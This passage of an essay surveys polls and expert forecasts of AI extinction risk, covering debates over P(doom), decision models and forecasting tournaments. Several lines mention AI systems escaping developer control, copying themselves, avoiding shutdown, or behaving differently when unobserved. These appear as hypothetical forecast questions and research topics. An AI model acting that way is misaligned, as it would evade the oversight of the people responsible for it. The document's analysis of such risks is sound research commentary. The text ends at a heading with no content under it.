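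The evidence that the public wants AI development to slow down is stronger than the evidence that it wants a halt. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. People who want a slower pace may disagree about the risk of extinction, since slowing down would also give workers more time to adjust.

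Public First also put its questions to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Americans differed mainly in how many thought destruction almost certain. In the United States 17% thought so, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, which implies about 11% in the other five. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

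A separate YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though fewer than half of those were very concerned. All these countries are rich Western democracies, so the results don't show what people in China or India think.

### The aircraft comparison

Many people hear a 10% chance of extinction as they would a safety warning about any other product. Axios has made the comparison with Boeing. Nobody would board an airliner if its own engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing, and a regulator who learned of the estimate would ground it.

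Under certification rules for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be so improbable that engineers usually aim for less than one in a billion flight hours. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.2 in a million per hour, or roughly 1,200 times that limit. The limit applies to each type of failure separately. It comes from a target of about one in ten million hours for all such failures together, which the 10% risk exceeds about twelvefold. These ratios don't account for the fact that extinction would kill everyone, while a crash kills hundreds of people.

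The comparison is imperfect because engineers can test a wing until it breaks and count failures across millions of flights, while the 10% for AI is a subjective probability. But people can make the comparison without believing the 10%. They can object that nobody can show the figure is wrong, whereas makers of aircraft and medicines must demonstrate safety before selling them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

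A better reply from developers is that when a regulator grounds an aircraft, its passengers are safe, but if one AI company stops, its rivals may continue and still put everyone at risk. This is the counterfactual argument again, and it is a much stronger objection to stopping a single company than to rules that bind all of them.

Medicines are a more favourable comparison for the developers, because regulators approve dangerous drugs for people who are ill enough. A cancer patient may sensibly accept a treatment with a 10% chance of killing him if the disease is more likely to do so. Someone who expects AI to cure that disease might accept high odds of catastrophe for the same reason. But the patient takes the risk only for himself, after a doctor has explained it, while an AI catastrophe would also harm the rest of humanity, who have not been asked and most of whom are not dying.

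### Hearing a sales pitch

Other people see AI companies' warnings of catastrophe as marketing. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and AI companies need vast sums for computing power. Strict rules might also protect established companies from newcomers. President Trump has gone further and called warnings about AI a "hoax".

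This reading seems less common than one might expect. Landymore (2026) interprets the Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* as showing that most Americans were "buying" the industry's warnings. Dima (2026) likewise reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that the public considers the researchers' warnings genuine.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have held both views. People who distrust an AI company may doubt its assurances that AI is safe but will probably still take its warnings seriously, and they may worry more because that company controls the technology. Distrust of AI companies is therefore poor evidence that people think the danger is invented.

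The suspicion that AI companies' warnings are marketing is reasonable, but a chief executive with a motive to exaggerate may still be right. The suspicion also fits some speakers badly. Geoffrey Hinton is not selling a model, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to give his warning. A listener who discounts everything the companies say still has to decide how much weight to give warnings from people like these.

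### Jobs, children and electricity bills

A third group thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already visible or close. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that he worried most about losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

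Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of 3,488 U.S. adults surveyed in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten agreed with Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. People who dismiss his estimate of a 25% chance of disaster as science fiction may still take his jobs forecast seriously.

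In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of widespread job losses (65%) as of extinction (33%). 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 62% worried about people losing the ability to make their own decisions. In YouGov's survey on technology, 79% of parents were concerned about technology's effects on children's development, nearly twice the share who feared the end of the human race.

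The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports on a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Residents can see the price of electricity on their monthly bills and ask the council to refuse a building permit, but they have no similar way to check the probability of extinction or act on it. They may also suspect that company leaders like to discuss a disaster in 2040 because it helps them avoid questions about local problems such as noise.

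Many people worry both about losing control of AI and about its effects on workers. About eight in ten adults told the AP that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Some measures, such as slowing AI development, would help with both. The two concerns compete only when time or money is short, for example when a legislature has time for only one AI bill in a session.

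People also disagree about where the danger to humanity would come from. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Some people who think AI could destroy humanity may therefore be thinking of a dictator or a terrorist, whereas the experts' estimates often concern systems that escape human control.

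### Who worries

In the United States, Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats about AI's threat to humanity, but Democrats are now more worried. In May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

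Concern about AI ending humanity has grown mostly among liberals. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Views of AI in daily life shifted in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% to 56% over the same years, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%.

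One poll does not fit this pattern well. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* found in early March 2026 that 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Republicans may have changed their minds by the autumn, when Trump was dismissing the warnings, or they may find a loss of control more believable than extinction.

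In the Politico poll, Trump voters and people on the left were closest on the most extreme answer, with 17% of each group thinking AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed more over what to do. On the left, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters, and nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

Concern varies somewhat with income. In the Fox poll, 59% of voters from households earning less than $50,000 were highly concerned about AI taking control. This group was also among the least likely to find AI useful in daily life, so they have less benefit to weigh against the danger. Men and women differed clearly in how useful they found AI, with men under 45 finding it the most useful and women without a college degree among those finding it the least useful. But Fox did not list either sex among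 the groups most worried about losing control.

Using AI or working in technology seems to do little to reduce people's fears. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. In YouGov's survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology feared that a technology would end the human race, slightly more than the 41% of Americans overall.

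### Low on the list

Many people can worry about a risk without treating it as a political priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that AI ranked low among the problems that concerned them. A year later, The Argument found much the same in the United States, where 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

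The Argument reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, and most of the voters who ranked it that high had other reasons.

The other 25% may still be sincere. A voter who can name only two issues may choose ones a government could fix before the next election, and Theusch isn't alone in feeling that he can't control what happens with AI. AI researchers, too, often give extinction a serious probability without making it their main concern. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears it will take a crisis to change that.

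The voters surveyed by The Argument answered before AI agents attacked other companies that summer and before the September warnings, so AI may well rank higher now. It had become a bigger political subject by October, when the AP described data centres as prominent in major midterm races. But that is weak evidence of a growing fear of extinction, because a candidate can campaign on data centres by promising to keep electricity bills down, without mentioning catastrophic risk.

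## Should a probability without a track record guide decisions?

Neither California's AI law nor Anthropic's capability thresholds use a probability of catastrophe. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should never use one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government must be able to justify a restriction to the people it restricts, and that nobody can justify a probability of extinction by AI well enough for that. They don't object to companies using such figures privately, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. But when they republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they judged the latest estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024.

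### Three ways to defend a number

A forecaster can defend a probability by induction, which means counting similar past cases, known as a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgment, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice was harder for political forecasters estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro, who could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. That may be slightly too strong, since the fate of other species is some evidence, but turning it into a percentage means guessing how well the comparison fits.

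Deduction from a theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether anyone could control the system.

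The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment backed by a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why such a record helps so little with rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. For the first to have a 95% chance of the better score would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors. It takes so many because the two differ only on the rarest events, and luck on all the others outweighs that difference.

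These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters get different questions. If both answered the same ones, their luck on the other events would cancel out. A rough calculation then gives about a hundred thousand questions under the logarithmic score, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Such a tournament could be run, given enough time. But the winner would have shown skill at the kinds of rare events in the tournament, such as bank failures or earthquakes, and we would still have to assume that this skill carries over to AI.

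The two also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment. They spend little time on why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others. Where that burden lies is not evidence about the size of the risk.

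Even a well-founded probability can fail to guide a decision, because people disagree about what counts as low. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

### Deciding without a number

An official who dismisses every estimate still has to decide what to do. In the earlier example, a ban that costs a thousandth as much as a catastrophe breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. An official who weighs costs and benefits and rejects that ban is acting as if it would lower the risk by less than that. She is still relying on an estimate, but nobody can challenge it because she hasn't stated it.

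Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that forecasts of existential risk are unreliable, also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. A reader commenting under their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. Sometimes one can tell that a measure reduces a danger without knowing how large the danger is, as with seat belts, but people who want restrictions can make the same argument for them.

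Their argument from legitimacy is stronger. A restriction burdens particular people, who can fairly ask for more than a hunch to justify it. But letting a company go ahead is also a decision, and it exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. If a government shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that AI is dangerous, it also needs to justify giving permission to those who doubt the equally controversial belief that AI is safe enough.

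Defenders of P(doom) sometimes reply that a subjective probability was never meant to be a measurement. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that the theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. This reply explains what the number means better than it shows that the number is useful. Yann LeCun could be consistent at 0.01% and Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, and their consistency would not help a legislator choose between the two estimates.

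A second commenter under the essay raised a problem that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and were sure that engineers would deflect it. The probability of disaster would be close to zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect it. P(doom) mixes the danger with the speaker's guess about what people will do to prevent it. A policymaker needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and very few published estimates include that information.

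An accurate probability of AI catastrophe would not show decision-makers which dangers to guard against. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but neglected to ask what form it would take. Even if the forecast had been exactly right, the company would still have missed laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a correct estimate of 10% for AI catastrophe would leave open whether to guard laboratories against terrorists or data centres against their own models.

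### Belief and plausibility

In May 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), which proposes keeping numbers but using more of them. It starts from the difference between randomness and ignorance. Someone who throws an ordinary die doesn't know which side will come up, but with AI people don't even know what is on the sides.

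He imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three you have seen, one has a star and two are blank.

- **Belief** in a star is 1/6, because you know of one side with a star.
- **Plausibility** is 4/6, because you can rule out only the two blank sides.

The gap between them, 3/6, is the share of the die you haven't seen. A forecaster who has to give a single probability must make an assumption about the hidden sides. If she assumes they resemble the visible ones, she gets 1/3. If she gives each hidden side an even chance of a star, she gets 2.5/6, or about 42%. Her listener hears only the result and can't tell how much of it came from the sides she had seen.

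Lohn divides an expert's view of AI catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the implied probability is C/(C + N). An expert who claims to understand the odds could arrive at a 25% probability with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, which leaves no ignorance. An expert with hardly any evidence either way could arrive at the same 25% with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003. Ignorance makes up the remaining 0.996, so the plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7%.

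Two people can be equally certain that there will be a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities, if each probability is that certainty divided by the sum of their certainties for and against a catastrophe. Suppose both are 0.05% certain that there will be one. If the first person is about 50% certain that there won't be, the resulting probability of catastrophe is about 0.1%. If the second is only 0.15% certain that there won't be, it is 25%. They agree on the evidence for a catastrophe, so it would make sense for them to discuss the evidence against it.

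Policymakers would need to ask experts just two more questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? High belief is a reason to act now, and low plausibility is a reason to spend the time on something else. If belief is low and plausibility high, which is probably the situation with AI, the obvious first step is to get more evidence, as by looking at another side of the die. A star would raise belief to 2/6 and a blank would lower plausibility to 3/6, so either result would shrink the gap from 3/6 to 2/6. For AI, that could mean paying for independent tests or research on how models behave when nobody is watching.

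The belief and plausibility figures don't settle what to do in the meantime. Lohn expects that very high plausibility may push governments towards more aggressive action, but another official could see the tiny belief figure and decide to wait. Combining experts' estimates is also a problem. For example, two experts might be 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each view as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the analyst treats it as certainty that nothing will happen, combined belief falls to 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. The analyst's interpretation of what the experts left unsaid can therefore change the result about tenfold.

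Lohn admits that experts may be no better at judging belief and plausibility than at judging probability. The die example also makes the method look more exact than it is, because a die has six known sides, while nobody has a list of all the ways AI development could go. An ignorance value of 0.996 is therefore itself a guess. The method is best for finding out what an expert means by 25%, which is useful even if it doesn't produce a better number.

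### How much risk is worth taking

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that people who agree on the probability of catastrophe could still make very different decisions. He asks how much risk would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth, and doesn't try to estimate the risk itself.

In his model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides once whether to use advanced AI. Without it, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at once. Being dead counts as zero. A year of life today is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year, roughly in line with the values that economists use for the United States. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year,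 after allowing for births. She should use AI if

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

The acceptable risk is the highest δ that passes this test. It depends heavily on risk aversion, which reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as it does in the formula for interest rates.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
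|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The fall from 35% to 4.9% occurs because a risk aversion of 2 puts a low ceiling on how much welfare wealth can add. If today's consumption is set at 1, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That comes to 6 today and would come to 7 with unlimited wealth. An immediate jump from 6 to 7 would make life only a sixth better, which would justify a risk of at most 1/7, about 14%. Ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk in the full model drops to 7.1%, even if AI delivered infinite wealth overnight. With a risk aversion close to 1, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters.

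Longer lives don't lose value in this way. A lower death rate and a chance of extinction both affect whether people are alive, so the planner can compare them directly. Even with a risk aversion of 3, she would accept a more than 25% chance of extinction to double life expectancy.

People can reasonably differ on how much risk to accept. Jones notes that someone poor has more to gain from growth and may accept a gamble that a rich person would refuse. A patient with an incurable disease cares more about whether AI could lengthen lives. Concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In a version of Jones's model where AI brings unlimited wealth and the planner discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 3 is 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and 91% if it halves the death rate.

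The 91% is a reason to distrust the model as a guide to policy. In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would be more cautious about extinction. The planner also can't spend money on safety or wait for the risk to fall, which are the options that Dario Amodei and others are arguing about. Jones presents the numbers as illustrations, but they show that people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about whether to build advanced AI.

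### Do 2% and 17% call for the same policy?

A commenter on Hanania's article about expert estimates claims that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction "prompt very similar policy responses". The commenter writes that the aim in both cases should be to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

The table of acceptable risks can be used to test the claim. The planner's decision depends on which figure she uses in only one of the six cases. With a risk aversion of 2 and no change in the death rate, she accepts a 2% risk and refuses a 17% one. With a risk aversion of 3 and no change in the death rate, she refuses both, although 2% is only just too high. In the other four cases she accepts both. The claim therefore holds in five of the six cases, but in four of those the planner goes ahead, which the claim's author would dislike.

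In another version of Jones's model, where the danger lasts as long as people use AI, a much smaller difference in risk can change the decision. With a risk aversion of 1 and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the planner uses AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a total extinction risk of about one in three. If the risk is 2% a year, she never starts. AI adds 10% to consumption each year. Because a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, a 2% risk means an expected loss of 12% of consumption, which exceeds that gain, while a 1% risk means a loss of only 6%.

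The commenter was thinking of measures that reduce the risk, though, and whether to support one of those depends on its cost. Suppose a measure halves the risk. It removes one percentage point from a 2% risk and 8.5 points from a 17% risk. Someone who accepts either estimate should support the measure if it costs less than 1% of the loss from a catastrophe. If it costs between 1% and 8.5% of that loss, only the person who accepts 17% should. Mandatory tests surely cost less than 1% of that loss, but a halt lasting decades might cost more.

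### Three decision rules

In this invented example, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the government has three options. It can carry on as now. It can require safeguards, such as outside tests and incident reports, which cost 1 unit, prevent 2 units of ordinary damage like hacking, and remove 30% of the catastrophic risk. Or it can halt the development of advanced AI, which costs 30 units and removes 80% of the risk; the rest remains because some developers abroad would continue. Experts put the risk without new measures at 0.1%, 2% or 17%. The table gives the expected loss in each case.

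| Option | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 20 | 170 |
| Safeguards | −0.3 | 13 | 118 |
| Halt | 30.2 | 34 | 64 |

**Expected value** means choosing the option with the lowest average loss. The halt has the lower average loss when the probability of catastrophe is above 6.2%, so an official who believes the 2% estimate should choose safeguards, and one who believes the 17% estimate should choose the halt. An official who finds all three estimates equally credible should use their mean, 6.4%, and narrowly choose the halt, even though two of the three favour safeguards. The 17% estimate accounts for most of that mean, so it matters whether the expert who gave it had any grounds for it.

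The same rule makes small reductions in risk look very valuable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman decided to move into AI safety. The reasoning was that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1% is no better founded than P(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

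**Precaution** means preparing for the worst credible case. At 17%, the halt has the lowest loss, so the government should choose it whatever the other experts think. This choice depends on which estimates count as credible. If the highest credible estimate were 5%, the loss would be 34 units with safeguards and 40 with the halt, so the same rule would favour safeguards. A stricter form of precaution ignores probabilities and considers only the worst possible outcome. That doesn't help here, because a catastrophe remains possible under all three options. The halt would even rank last, since the losses it causes would add to those from the catastrophe.

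**Robustness** means choosing measures that do well across the whole range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Safeguards qualify because they do better than carrying on in every column, but the halt does worse than carrying on at 0.1% and 2%. However, the reader who questioned their claim about restrictions asked whether policies should also do well if the risk is high, and at 17% the expected loss with safeguards is almost twice that with the halt.

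A more demanding test of robustness compares each option with the best one at each estimate of the risk. Safeguards could be as much as 54 units worse than the best option, if the risk is 17%, while the halt could be at most 30.5 units worse, if the risk is 0.1%. An official who wants to avoid the larger mistake should choose the halt, unless she can lower the top of the range of estimates below about 12%.

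Safeguards are nevertheless the sensible place to start. Under all three estimates, they are better than doing nothing, and incident reports might show which estimate is closest while a halt is still possible. This approach works only if the warning arrives in time, which is the same problem as in the evidence dilemma.

### What would settle it

Although nobody can score a forecast of extinction, people can score forecasts of events that might come before it. Harford sees this as the advantage of AIRO, a Forecasting Research Institute project in which AI models estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes. The smallest involve a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, and people can observe whether those happen. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that the models update their forecasts every week and also estimate how the risks would change if AI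 advanced faster or slower.

Harford gives the models' estimate for AI killing about a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The LEAP experts' overall figures, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), are 0.3% and 2%. The similarity is weak evidence, because the models search the web and can find the experts' answers there. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But he counts conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. A government that wants to know how a halt would change the risk is asking a conditional question.

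Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and some have already been checked. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. This weakens low estimates of catastrophic risk that depend on slow progress. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters, if anyone, over AI experts. It doesn't show that rapid progress is as dangerous as the experts fear.

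The choice of events to forecast matters as much as the scoring. An AI disaster that killed at least 50 people would do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts on the LEAP panel were right about extinction, because both groups expect such a disaster by 2050. A useful test needs an event on which the two groups' forecasts differ and which both accept in advance as relevant to extinction risk.

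Suppose one side gives a 20% chance each year that an AI system will escape its developer's control and survive for a month, and the other side gives 2%. Such an escape would shift the odds tenfold in favour of the first side. A year without one would shift them towards the second side by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.98/0.80). Even ten years without one would shift them by a factor of about 7.6, less than a single escape would, and ten years is the whole period for which Evan Hubinger gave his estimate.

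## Do earlier views decide what people take from an estimate?

Two newspaper readers can read the same report and end up further apart than before, even if neither makes a mistake. They have not agreed in advance which events would count for or against their views, as two forecasters can.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of news, shows how this happens. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and

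odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the news is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose three people read a warning from an employee of an AI company that the technology will kill everyone. Ana had put the risk at 1%. She trusts the employee and thinks such a warning is five times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, so her odds rise from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, or about 4.8%. Ben also started at 1%, but he suspects the warning is marketing and thinks it only 1.2 times more likely if the danger is real, so he ends at about 1.2%. Clara trusts the employee as much as Ana does, but she started at 20% and ends at about 56%.

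Ana and Clara were 19 percentage points apart before the warning and 51 points apart after it, although they gave it the same weight.

An editorial in the journal *Nature* made an argument similar to Ben's, that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms". *Big bang, low bar* replies that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss scientists such as Stuart Russell, and that the bar for taking a danger of this kind seriously should be low. Ben can accept both points and still learn nothing from a company's warning if he thinks the company would issue it whether or not the danger is real, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. To lower his estimate, he would have to believe that insiders warn more often when there is no danger.

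### When a warning damages the person who gives it

These likelihood ratios can come from assuming that the employee is either a straight talker, who warns only if the danger is real, or a salesman, who warns either way. Ana and Clara think there is an 80% chance that he is a straight talker. If the danger is real, he is certain to warn. If it isn't, he warns only if he is a salesman, so the chance of a warning is 20%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.2, or 5. Ben's ratio of 1.2 corresponds to a one-in-six chance that the employee is a straight talker.

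The same calculation shows what the warning does to their trust in him.

| Reader | Risk before | Risk after | Chance he is a straight talker, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 4.8% | 80% | 4% |
| Ben | 1% | 1.2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Clara | 20% | 56% | 80% | 44% |

Ana thinks extinction is very unlikely, so she finds a sales motive a much better explanation for the man's warning than a real danger, and her trust in him collapses. She has followed the rule correctly, though to others this looks like prejudice against him. If she now distrusts his colleagues too, their warnings will change her view much less than his did.

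If his colleagues' warnings were independent and Ana trusted each colleague as much as she first trusted him, three warnings would take her past 50%, while Ben would need 26. In practice, people at the same few companies read the same papers and talk to each other, so the tenth warning adds much less evidence than the first.

### Four months of argument

Real people may be less consistent than Ana, Ben and Clara. The largest test of whether argument narrows their disagreements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts.

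According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The experts and superforecasters differed most, in percentage points, on AI. The experts put the chance that it causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views rather than weighing it as Bayesians would, especially on questions so distant that nobody will ever confront them with the right answer. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI forecasts would be.

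Part of the result is consistent with Bayes' rule. If both groups had given every argument the same weight, their odds would have stayed about eight times apart. But their estimates should still have moved, unless everyone already knew the arguments or the arguments cancelled out. A good Bayesian would also treat a capable opponent's forecast as evidence in itself.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. An argument about AI can't easily account for that, whereas a general view of how dangerous the world is can. (So can a habit of writing 1% where someone else would write 0.1%.)

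The tournament may also have made persuasion harder than it had to be. In comments under the institute's announcement, participants described asynchronous threads, teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive, by which time one of them had forgotten most of what he had written. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts' views are also partly those of one community, effective altruism, in which concern about AI risk is common. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

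### Sceptics and the concerned

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more conversation. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

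Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups also gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

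When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a collapse in well-being, the two groups' estimates were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. A newspaper that printed only the figures for 2100 would have made the groups seem much further apart.

The institute attributes much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often led to the extinction of other species, such as the large mammals of most continents. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

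Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

Part of the reason is logical, since a person's current estimate should already equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives an event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, his estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, his estimate will fall to 0.41%. The weighted average of the two is still 1%. Even if the event happens, his estimate will only about triple, leaving him far from somebody at 25%.

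Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. A trusted colleague who changes his mind has probably learned something, so this need not be conformity. But it means that a published estimate may influence a sceptic less than seeing another sceptic take it seriously.

Some sceptics disliked that label. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% risk and a 25% risk.

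### How the 2022 forecasts have turned out

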